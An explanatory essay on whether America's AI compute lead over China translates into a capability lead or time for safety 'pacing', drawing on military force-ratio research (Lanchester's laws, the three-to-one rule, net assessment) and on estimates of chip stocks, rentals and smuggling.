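# Does a lead in computing power give a lead in AI capability, or time for safety?

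## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips. The computing power those chips supply, called *compute*, limits what a company or country can build and how many people can use it. The United States has several times as much AI compute as China. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), puts the ratio at roughly seven to one and the lead of American AI models over Chinese ones at six to nine months. It is not obvious how these two leads are related, or whether either gives the United States time to make its AI systems safe. Specialists had argued about this for years before it became a political dispute in the autumn of 2026.

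The dispute began with the AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asked developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, a policy called *pacing*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. In July, some employees of the leading companies had already asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

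President Trump rejected the idea within two days, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge. In August, David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of the administration's AI policy, had similarly warned that an AI regulator would handicap the United States because China would not bind itself in the same way (Fortune, 2026). Leavy (2026) raised the same objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. All of these critics assume that the American lead is small enough for a slowdown to erase.

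Others replied that critics understate the lead by measuring the wrong thing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, concedes that American research is only a few months ahead, but argues that the real advantage is a ninefold lead in compute, which gives the US room to pace its development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had earlier made a similar argument about regulation, comparing a cost of perhaps 1 or 2 percent for concrete safety demands with a tenfold compute advantage. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported the view of Chinese experts that both American camps want to contain China and differ only about the means.

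### Compute and its three uses

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*. Training a model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training material. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, which is measured in *operations*, each a single addition or multiplication.

People use "compute" to mean either a chip's speed, in operations per second, or the total number of operations a training run uses. Multiplying speed by time gives the total. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) if they never had to wait for data, though in practice they often do. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 25,000, and cites expert estimates that a single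 frontier model could need millions by 2030.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a simple count of them is misleading. Analysts instead convert every type into one standard chip, usually the H100, which the American company Nvidia designed for data centers. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two *H100 equivalents*. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the Chinese company Huawei obtained about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, through a proxy company and in breach of American rules. The commentary equates them to about 1 million H100s. The usual conversion compares speed and leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality, so it is a rough guide to what a large cluster can do.

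A developer can use its compute to train models, run experiments, or serve users. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs that test whether a new method works before the developer tries it in a large run. Serving users takes compute because a finished model runs on chips every time it answers a question or carries out a task. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, relies on all three uses when it argues that the country with the most compute keeps the advantage.

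How compute is split between the uses matters as much as the total. RAND points out that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train their frontier models. It compares chips to production lines, since a manufacturer with few lines can still make one flagship product but not many. The uses are also becoming harder to separate. When a developer sets copies of its own model to work on AI research, the chips running those copies are used both to serve a user and to do research.

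### Developers, the frontier and export controls

A *developer* is a company or laboratory that trains its own large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A firm that only builds apps on another company's model is not a developer. Individual developers train models, whereas a national total combines the computing power of many competing companies. Parrack puts the American lead at ninefold between the two countries, but at about 3.5-fold between one leading American developer and one Chinese counterpart.

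The *frontier* is the set of the most capable models at a given date. It advances as better models are built, so a model can fall behind it without getting worse. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) described competition at the frontier as the race to build the most powerful and capable systems, and said that three resources will decide it: energy, talent and compute. In his judgment, China lags meaningfully only in compute. Outsiders can assess a developer's position relative to the frontier only from its released models, and developers usually have newer ones in-house.

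*Export controls* are government limits on what companies may sell abroad. According to RAND, the American controls on AI hardware restrict China's imports of advanced AI chips, its purchases of the equipment for making them, and its use of leading contract manufacturers such as TSMC. The main series of measures began in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* stresses that they reached beyond American companies and drew in Japan and the Netherlands, somewhat against their will. Dutch participation matters because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines on which TSMC's advantage depends, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains. CSIS argues that the controls are aimed at advanced AI, and that restricting semiconductors is a means to that end. The controls do not block all access. The Decoder, summarising a policy paper from Anthropic,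 lists chip smuggling and the use of American compute through data centers in other countries as ways around them. A rule about hardware also does nothing directly to stop *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### From chips to time for safety

The argument that a lead in chips gives time for safety has three steps. More chips lead to better models, better models give a lead of some months, and that lead gives time for safety. There is a reason to believe each step. For the first, Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, appeals to the *scaling laws*, regularities that link increases in computing power to increases in capability and have more than a decade of evidence behind them. The reason for the second is that a rival needs time to match the better models. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a well-known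 case for the third. It argues that every month of lead matters for safety, because two rivals in a tight race will abandon caution for fear of each other.

A chain like this can lose a lot at each step, and the word "lead" hides the losses, because people use it for all four quantities. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei never settles which capabilities a lead covers, how large it is or how long it lasts. Four terms keep the quantities separate:

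- The *compute ratio* is one side's compute divided by the other's. It means little until one knows what is being counted: all chips, or only those on a particular job.
- The *capability gap* is the difference between what the two sides' best models can do at the same date.
- *Lead time* is how long the follower needs to reach what the leader has today.
- The *safety margin* is the part of a lead that its holder can spend on safety and still be ahead.

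Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have 900,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents, so the compute ratio, counting all chips, is nine. Alder uses 600,000 of its chips to serve customers and 200,000 to run experiments, which leaves 100,000 to train its next model. Birch has few customers and trains on 50,000 chips for the same number of weeks, so the ratio for the training run is two. If Birch's methods also get twice as much out of each chip, the two developers have equal *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it (100,000 × 1 against 50,000 × 2). Their models are then about equally good, so the capability gap is roughly zero even though Alder has nine times as many chips.

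Suppose instead that Alder does pull ahead. Its best model completes 80 out of 100 difficult engineering tasks, and Birch's completes 50. Customers would notice a gap of 30 tasks at once. What it is worth in months depends on how fast Birch is improving:

lead time = capability gap ÷ the follower's rate of improvement

Birch reaches Alder's present score in three months if it gains ten tasks a month, and in fifteen months if it gains two. Alder's further progress doesn't affect this lead time, which is measured to Alder's score today. Real progress is less steady, and a follower that copies can improve suddenly. Still, the formula explains how a gap that looks large can give very little lead time when the whole field is progressing quickly.

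If Alder had the longer lead, fifteen months, and stopped improving its models while Birch kept going at the same rate, Birch would catch up after fifteen months. The safety margin therefore can't be longer than the lead time, and it may be much shorter. Alder can see only the models that Birch has released, and if Birch might be holding one that is ten months ahead of those, Alder can count on no more than five months. If thieves copied Alder's weights for Birch, Alder would lose those five months immediately, which is why Parrack calls the American lead functionally illusory while the developers' security is weak.

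A third developer can also limit Alder's margin. If Cedar, in the same country as Alder, is one month behind it, then Alder's margin is at most a month, whatever Birch does. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but each still has a reason not to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

Parrack grants that the lead in research is short, and relies instead on the compute behind it. If AI systems take over more of the research, a developer with more chips can do research faster, and so could regain a lead it had given up for safety. His argument depends less on the months of lead that exist today than on how much extra chips will speed up research later.

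### Four positions on what the ratio is worth

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that the United States has far more AI chips than China. They disagree about what follows from this. The positions below can overlap; Parrack, for example, holds parts of two.

Some hold that compute decides who leads in AI. Anthropic, for example, argues that a shortage of compute is what limits Chinese developers, and that closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

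Others think that efficiency gains and copying erase the advantage, because a follower can distill a leader's model and better methods and hardware keep making any given capability cheaper to reach. On the trends in an older CNAS report, that cost falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, though the report also expected developers without access to newer chips to fall behind at the frontier.

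RAND's commentary argues instead that the ratio mainly affects how much AI a country can run. On this view, China may match the best American models and still run only about a tenth as many "AI workers" across its economy as the United States.

The remaining position is that a compute lead mostly encourages *racing*, in which each side cuts safety work or speeds up because the other is close. The Cairo Review describes two countries in a struggle that many in Washington treat as zero-sum. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that would keep it in second place permanently.

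## What military analysts learned from counting forces

Military analysts have studied for more than a century what a large numerical advantage predicts, a question much like the one about chips. Their usual measure is the *force ratio*, one side's troops or weapons divided by the other's. They built mathematical models on it, but when they tested it against hundreds of battles, it predicted the outcomes much less well than they had expected.

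### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much the size of a force should matter in battle. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) sets out the mathematics. Two forces, Red and Green, have R and G units left at any moment. Each unit destroys enemy units at a fixed rate, called its effectiveness, which is r for a Red unit and g for a Green one.

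Suppose that every unit can see the enemy and aim at it. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Here dR/dt is the change in Red's numbers per unit of time. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity starts positive, it stays positive, so Green must run out of units first. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the *square* of its numbers, which gives the square law its name. Numbers are squared because a larger force both destroys the enemy faster and takes longer to destroy.

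If 200 Red units fight 100 Green units that are each three times as effective, Red's strength is 1 × 200² = 40,000 and Green's is 3 × 100² = 30,000. Red wins with 100 units left, because the difference in strength is 10,000, or 100².

Now suppose that nobody can aim. Each side's artillery fires blindly into the area where the enemy is, so a side with more units in that area also takes more hits:

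dR/dt = −gRG and dG/dt = −rRG

This time the constant quantity is rR − gG, and strength is effectiveness times numbers, without squaring them, which is called the linear law. In the same battle, Red's strength is 1 × 200 = 200 and Green's is 3 × 100 = 300, so Green wins with about 33 units left. Lanchester thought that the linear law also described hand-to-hand fighting, where surplus soldiers have to wait for someone to fight. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) similarly applies the linear law to ancient battles and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire. Under the square law, as *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out, an army can make up for poor skill with a fairly small increase in numbers, which it can't do under the linear law.

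So at a ratio of two to one, either side can win depending on how they fight, and a good commander can influence how they fight. If Green fights the 200 Reds in two batches of 100, it wins even under the square law. By MacKay's equations, Green has about 82 units left after the first batch and 58 after the second.

Real battles fit neither law well. Researchers have tried replacing the square with the exponent that best fits the records, but MacKay reports that this exponent varies enormously from battle to battle. He cites one analysis of many battles that implies an exponent of about 0.7, which means that doubling an army multiplies its strength by 1.6, compared with 4 under the square law. He concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle, though they do force people to think about its conditions.

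### The three-to-one rule

Soldiers had long used a cruder rule, that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to succeed. Nobody knows where it comes from, and the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and the 3-1 Rule* found no original statement that would show what it means. The institute continues the work of Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer and historian who collected data on battles. Dupuy asked whether the ratio counted men, weapons or firepower, and thought that none of these meant much without knowing the circumstances.

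The three-to-one rule became politically important in the 1980s, when the Warsaw Pact had larger forces in Europe than NATO. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1982 that the Soviet Union could not win quickly there. According to Wikipedia's article *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*, his reasons included the difficulty of a surprise attack, slow Soviet mobilisation and the strength of NATO's defences in built-up areas. The rule helped his case because the Pact's overall advantage was less than three to one.

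Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, objected that a fixed threshold leaves out how a battle develops. In his own model, the attacker presses harder or eases off according to its losses, and the defender can give up ground to save troops. Epstein also cited a US Army agency's study of 598 battles fought between 1600 and 1973. Attackers with at least three to one in manpower won 74 percent of the time, while those with less, including some who were moderately outnumbered, still won 58 to 63 percent of the time.

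The argument peaked in 1989 in the journal *International Security*. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data, Dupuy defended them, and the editors then ended the exchange. The institute quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, who thought the deeper issue was whether static measures like force ratios can capture military power at all. White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, disputes Mearsheimer's reassuring conclusion and calls his statements about NATO's capability clearly wrong.

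The dispute was partly about scale, since Mearsheimer defended the 3:1 rule as one about local breakthroughs, and a ratio that holds locally may not hold across a continent. Davis (1995) worked out how the local and overall ratios differ in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*. He assumed the square law within each sector of the front and defined the break-even point as the force ratio at which both sides shrink by the same percentage per day. If that ratio is three attackers to one defender, each defending unit must be 3² = 9 times as effective as an attacking one. Good terrain and prepared positions are supposed to provide that advantage.

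But attackers concentrate their forces in a few sectors. If 100 defending units are spread evenly over ten sectors, an attacker with 150 units can send 30 into each of three sectors, outnumbering the defenders there three to one, and use the other 60 to keep the remaining defenders busy. Davis estimates that the break-even ratio for a whole theatre with many sectors is about 1.5 to 1. In mobile combat, where the defender has no particular advantage, it may be 0.8 or 0.9 to 1. The figure depends mostly on strategy, command and timing, and a model of an individual sector includes none of these.

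The battle records give the rule little support. The Dupuy Institute's *The World War I Cases from the Division-level Database* tests a 2014 US Army manual's statement that defenders have historically had a better than even chance against an attacker with three times their strength. The table below covers 570 division-level engagements between 1904 and 1991, after the institute removed attacks that were only probes. It merges some of the institute's smaller categories.

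| Attacker's strength ÷ defender's | Attacker won | Engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 52% | 62 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 62% | 133 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 66% | 108 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 80% | 49 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 83% | 48 |
| 3 to 3.5 | 70% | 40 |
| 3.5 to 4 | 76% | 29 |
| 4 to 6 | 73% | 55 |
| 6 to 8 | 88% | 17 |
| 8 and over | 100% | 19 |

An attacker's chance of winning doesn't jump at a three-to-one advantage in troops. Attackers win more often than not even when the forces are equal, and extra troops seem to make no difference between two to one and six to one. A very large advantage does look decisive, but only 19 engagements were that lopsided.

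In the same table, betting on the larger side in every engagement would have been right about 69 percent of the time, if a draw counts as a success for the defender, and so would always betting on the attacker without counting any troops. Dupuy argued that battles are not random samples. They usually happen only when both sides think they have a chance, and a commander attacks with few troops when he expects surprise or superior quality to make up the difference. So the recorded ratios already reflect the commanders' judgment of the factors that the ratios don't measure.

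Differences in quality are clear when two armies take turns attacking at similar odds. In the fighting around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, German attacks at odds between about 1.2 to 1 and 1.9 to 1 failed 6 percent of the time, while Soviet attacks at similar odds failed half the time. The institute infers that German divisions were two or three times as good as Soviet ones. The Soviet Union still won the war despite this disadvantage in quality.

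### Does material superiority predict victory?

A country might lose many battles and still win the war by outproducing its enemy. In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle examined the broader question of whether material strength predicts victory. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted existing explanations of victory into numbers, technology and *force employment*, meaning how an army uses what it has. He found that the standard measures of material strength, such as population, economic output, troop numbers and military spending, predicted the winner hardly better than a coin toss.

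Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, got a similar result for armed disputes between states. The usual measure in political science is a ratio built from the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines population, steel production, military spending and other data into one number. That ratio predicted who came out ahead barely better than random guessing. Carroll and Kenkel then gave a machine-learning program the same underlying data without reducing them to a ratio. By their measure, the resulting score predicted outcomes ten times better. The material data were therefore informative, and much of the failure came from compressing them into a single ratio. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still lists such composite indexes among the standard tools of the field, even though power has so many dimensions that it is hard to measure.

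Biddle's own explanation was force employment. He argued that since about 1918, firepower has been so deadly that an army survives only if it uses what he called the modern system, which combines cover and concealment, dispersed small units that can act independently, close cooperation between infantry, armour and artillery, and deep defences with reserves behind them. An army that masters this system suffers far smaller losses from superior weapons. He compared battles in which materiel and skill favoured different outcomes. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British line with little material advantage. At Goodwood in Normandy in July 1944, a British attack with far more tanks and control of the air stalled against a deep German defence.

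Numbers still matter. Kugler, reviewing the book in *Military Power* (2005), reads Biddle as giving force employment a role equal to that of size and technology. The Dupuy Institute agrees that neither Lanchester's theory nor the three-to-one rule has empirical support, but adds that forecasts based on force employment also have a poor record. This may be partly because skill is easier to recognise after a battle than before it.

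The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) reports a study of 381 battles since 1900 by Michael Beckley, another political scientist, in which income per head was the best single predictor of victory. Rich countries tend to have better-educated soldiers, better maintenance and better organisation. On this account, Biddle is right that skill wins battles, but a developed economy helps produce that skill. A compute lead could work in the same way if the company with more chips can also run more experiments and hire better researchers. The number of chips and the quality of the methods would then not be separate advantages.

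### The Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is evidence that a material lead matters. Aschenbrenner uses it in *Situational Awareness* to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had months to dig in, and the usual rule is that an attacker needs three or even five times the manpower of a dug-in defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to guided munitions, early stealth, better sensors and better tank sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might be equally decisive, because such systems could do decades of military research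 in that time.

Biddle disagreed about the cause. In a 1996 essay, "Victory Misunderstood", which the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* discusses, he argued that the result was so one-sided because advanced technology interacted with a very large difference in skill, not mainly because of the technology itself. The Iraqis dug poor positions, often failed to post forces that could warn of an attack, and counterattacked slowly. American crews could use their sights and guns to exploit each of these mistakes at long range. US Marines with much older tanks also suffered very few losses, which is hard to explain if the result depended on having the newest equipment.

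He also used a computer simulation of the battle of 73 Easting, where an American cavalry regiment destroyed much of an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade. This let him change one thing at a time. In the simulation, American losses rose sharply when the Americans lost their technical advantages, and also when the Iraqis kept their old weapons but stopped making their worst mistakes.

Under Lanchester's square law, if two forces of 3,000 tanks fought to the end, one side's tanks would have to be roughly fifty times as effective as the other's for it to lose only 31. The comparison is loose because aircraft destroyed many of the Iraqi tanks, but a better gunsight alone doesn't make a tank fifty times better, while two advantages that multiply each other might. MacKay describes another effect that fits this war. When a small, technologically superior force has plenty of targets and the larger force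 can't bring its numbers to bear, the early fighting follows the linear law even though both sides can aim, so numbers matter much less.

Biddle's evidence is limited, because his simulation depends on its assumptions and a single war can't show how often skill and technology interact in this way. He and Aschenbrenner agree that the technology mattered, but disagree about what it would have achieved against a competent enemy, which is the relevant case for AI. Chinese developers train models that are months behind the American ones on far fewer chips, which suggests they are well organised. If Biddle is right, a lead over them would be worth far less than the casualty figures of 1991 suggest.

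### Net assessment

Some analysts concluded that they should instead compare the rivals as whole systems over time, including how each would use its forces and what each believes about the other. This approach is called *net assessment*. *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall, 1966), a short conference paper, already contains its main ideas. Andrew Marshall was an economist at RAND, the American research institute, and later led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades.

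Marshall complained that most published estimates simply listed forces. He called this "an evasion of the problem", because a list doesn't show what one country's forces can do to another's. In 1940 Germany defeated French and British armies that were about as large and well equipped as its own. People who write about Asian militaries today often tabulate ships, aircraft and budgets in the same way, and The Diplomat's *Problems of Estimating Military Power Revisited* (2015) recommends Marshall's paper to them.

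Marshall held that power exists only in relation to a particular opponent and a particular situation, or "contingency". Distance, bases and supply lines can matter more than totals. One study he admired mapped where in Asia the United States and China could each keep a given number of units supplied. The two countries could supply equal forces surprisingly far inland, even near India's northern borders, where many people assumed that China had the advantage. Marshall even doubted that power is transitive, since A might be stronger than B, and B stronger than C, without A being stronger than C.

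Marshall also noticed that military planners tend to copy their rivals. If the other side buys bombers, they buy bombers, though air defences might be more useful. Arms-control proposals had the same bias towards equal forces. At a conference on surprise attack in 1958, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while Soviet delegates wanted to monitor ground troops. Each side tried to persuade the other that it misunderstood modern war. Marshall thought the West could have proposed a trade in which each side watched what it feared most, but nobody did. Western planners could have seen that this trade was possible only if they knew how the Soviets judged the balance, even if the Soviets judged it wrongly.

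The last part of the paper is about organisations. Analysts usually explained Soviet weapons as the product of a coherent plan. When Marshall and his colleague Joseph Loftus reconstructed how the Soviet forces had actually developed, they found it almost impossible to believe there had been one. The atomic and missile programs began under Stalin, while military doctrine stagnated, and the forces changed very little in the mid-1950s, when officers were actively debating doctrine. When a tank marshal argued for tanks, Marshall took him to be speaking for the tank forces, whatever he privately thought. A RAND planning game gave further evidence, as its players designed forces far tidier and more efficient than any real country had. Marshall concluded that forecasting more than four or five years ahead requires understanding how the rival's bureaucracy makes decisions.

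The Pentagon office set out to put this into practice. The Lexington Institute's *Time For A New Military Net Assessment* describes the office's original task as examining the balance of power between the West and the Soviet bloc. Its analysts looked for asymmetries (differences in what each side had, wanted or was good at), followed trends over many years, and tried to reconstruct how the rival saw the competition. Barry Watts, who served two tours there, later wrote a study of how to choose the criteria for such judgments, a problem for which the office never found a formula.

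Critics object to this flexibility. The office classified most of its assessments, so outsiders cannot compare its forecasts with what happened. Schutte's *Casting Net Assessment* describes the people around Marshall as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share methods and assumptions. Such a network can pass on blind spots as well as good habits. Anyone with enough battle records can show that the three-to-one rule is wrong, but there is no similar record for net assessment. Marshall's paper acknowledges a related weakness, which is that the method needs good models of how military organisations behave, and nobody had any in 1966. Net assessment is therefore more useful for raising questions than for making predictions.

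### What to ask of a compute ratio

Dupuy's complaint about the three-to-one rule also applies to Parrack's ninefold American lead in compute, because the ratio of total chips can differ greatly from the ratio of chips used in a single training run. The imaginary developer Birch narrowed its disadvantage against Alder by concentrating its chips on a training run, much as Davis's attackers concentrate their troops on a few sectors. The chips that Alder kept out of its training run were still useful. MacKay shows that an army can be strongest with as much as half of its force in support, if the support troops make the fighting troops more effective. Similarly, chips that serve paying customers may earn the money for the next training run.

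Marshall also warned against adding up the forces of an alliance, because its members have different interests and coordinate badly. The problem is worse for the American compute total, which combines companies that compete with each other. Their combined compute would matter in a race against China only if they pooled it or agreed to slow down together.

The value of a compute lead also depends on what the compute is for. A ninefold lead might be ample for running a large workforce of AI copies, much less useful for keeping the best model out of a rival's reach, and no help to a developer that wants to stop training for six months. Each of these is a separate contingency in Marshall's sense. In each one, the benefit may grow quickly or slowly with the amount of compute, and the exponent in Lanchester's laws measures this kind of growth. If doubling the compute improves a model only slightly,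 even a large ratio may produce a small capability gap.

Marshall would also have asked how the Chinese government judges the balance. American officials mostly discuss who has the best model. Chinese officials may care more about how widely their industries use AI, or about making their own chips, so both sides could believe they are doing well. Decisions about using an American lead for safety belong to companies with customers, investors and competing departments, and to a government that may disagree with them. Arguments about using the lead this way often treat the United States as one careful decision-maker.

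The military comparison fails in two ways. First, in Lanchester's models, an advantage grows during the battle because the stronger side destroys units that would have fired back. A developer that trains a better model destroys none of its rival's chips, so the rival keeps improving, and there is no reason to expect a lead in compute to follow the square law. Export controls come closest to an attack on the other side's forces, but they mostly affect future supply. Second, competition between AI developers has no point at which one side surrenders and the counting stops.

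The other difference is that developers can copy each other faster than armies can. An army needs years to acquire its enemy's skill, which is why Lanchester could treat effectiveness as fixed. A developer can adopt a published training method within weeks, or steal an unpublished one. The effect on the value of a compute lead depends on what the follower copies. If it copies only methods, both sides get the same amount out of each chip, and the number of chips then matters more. If it copies the finished model, either by stealing the weights or, less completely, by distillation, it gains much of what the leader's chips produced without having those chips, though it still needs chips to run the copy.

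## How the compute lead is counted

Some published estimates put the American compute lead over China at 3.5 to 1, and others put it as high as 49 to 1. Most of this spread comes from differences in what analysts count. Some count all the AI chips in each country, while others count the chips its companies own, the chips it adds in a year, or the chips a single developer can use.

No public register of AI chips exists, so every estimate relies on indirect evidence. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the independent research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to work out where chips have gone. It estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts compute by owner instead. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just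 over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, forecasts how much compute each country would add in 2026.

| Source and date | Basis of the count | US to China |
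|---|---|---|
| Parrack, October 2026 | One leading American developer and one Chinese counterpart | 3.5 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project, for 2024 | Share of the world's advanced AI chips (75% and 15%) | 5 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | Capacity of AI supercomputers | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute that ended up in each country since 2022 (72% and 10%) | 7 to 1 |
| Hoover Institution, November 2026 | "Compute capacity", with no further definition | 7 to 1 |
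| Parrack, October 2026 | All AI compute in each country | 9 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | Total operations on each side | 10 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for 2026 | Chips added in a year, with smuggling | 11 or 12 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips owned by five American companies and by all Chinese companies, without smuggled chips (71% and 5%) | 14 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for 2026 | Chips added in a year, with no exports or smuggling | 31 to 1 |

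The rise from 5 to 1 in 2024 to 7 or 9 to 1 in 2026 doesn't establish a trend, because the methods behind the figures differ too much. Epoch AI's count of owners is better evidence because it uses the same method throughout, and it shows that the Chinese share of world compute has fallen over time.

### Chips owned and chips added

A country's *stock* of compute is all it has, and its *flow* is what it adds in a year. In the table, the three highest ratios for chips added or owned depend heavily on whether the analyst counted stock or flow and on who can buy the chips.

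The Institute for Progress forecast that American companies would produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s in 2026, and Chinese companies 167,000. The B300 was Nvidia's best chip when the forecast came out, and equals about 3.8 H100s. The forecast assumed that three-quarters of the American chips would stay in the United States and the rest would go to other countries:

0.75 × 6,890,000 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

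If smugglers divert 4 percent of American production to China, they bring in about 276,000 B300 equivalents, more than all Chinese factories make, and the ratio falls to 11.7. The institute also considered what would happen if Washington allowed exports of the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with half the B300's performance at about half the price. If China bought 45 percent of what Nvidia was planning to produce, the ratio would fall to 2.4. It would fall to 1.7 if the factories couldn't expand and every chip sold to China meant one fewer for customers elsewhere. In the most extreme of the institute's nine scenarios, the whole American industry sells on this scale, and China adds slightly more compute than the United States does. Astral Codex Ten rounds the ratios in the main scenarios to 31 to 1, 10 to 1 and 2 to 1, and notes that the American lead looks larger in newly added compute than in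 total compute because it is still growing.

New chip sales can quickly change how much of the total compute each country holds. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's chips make up about 60 percent of all the compute ever sold. Suppose that the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. Six of those ten units are then from the past year, and the two countries will add about 15 more in the next. If they split the new units 31 to 1, the US lead in total compute rises from 9 to 1 to 16 to 1. With smuggling, the split is 11.7 to 1, and the lead rises only to about 10.5 to 1. If the split is 2.4 to 1, the lead drops to 3.6 to 1, so a single year of loose export policy could undo most of a lead that took many years to build.

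### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese developer might train a model on an Nvidia chip that sits in a Malaysian data center and is rented from the Singaporean company that owns it. A count by location assigns the chip to Malaysia, and a count by owner assigns it to Singapore. Only a count by user assigns it to China. The same problem arises outside China, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out.

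For most of 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent American chips abroad. In August, an American agency was mapping how they did it, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). If Chinese developers rented half as much compute abroad as they had at home, a lead of 9 to 1 would in practice be 6 to 1, even if none of the rented chips had been counted in the American total. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access as part of a race to plug the most visible leak. Companies now need a licence to use advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms.

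American compute also helps Chinese developers when American data centers run their models for customers, and no rule on renting to those developers would stop this. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, observes that American cloud infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread. Every method in the table counts the chips used this way as American.

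Smuggled chips are harder to count because everyone involved hides them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number from both ends of the trade. For the export end, Epoch collected indictments and press investigations about missing chips. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In another, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had located only about 86,000 at its sites. The alleged diversions, most of them unproven, total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch then adjusted this total for chips that never reached China and for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25 percent of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but allowed for a range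 of 10 to 80 percent.

On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the volume each handled. The two approaches gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents. The combined estimate was 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A cruder check gives a similar figure. *The China syndrome* values the restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion, which would buy about 560,000 H100 equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case.

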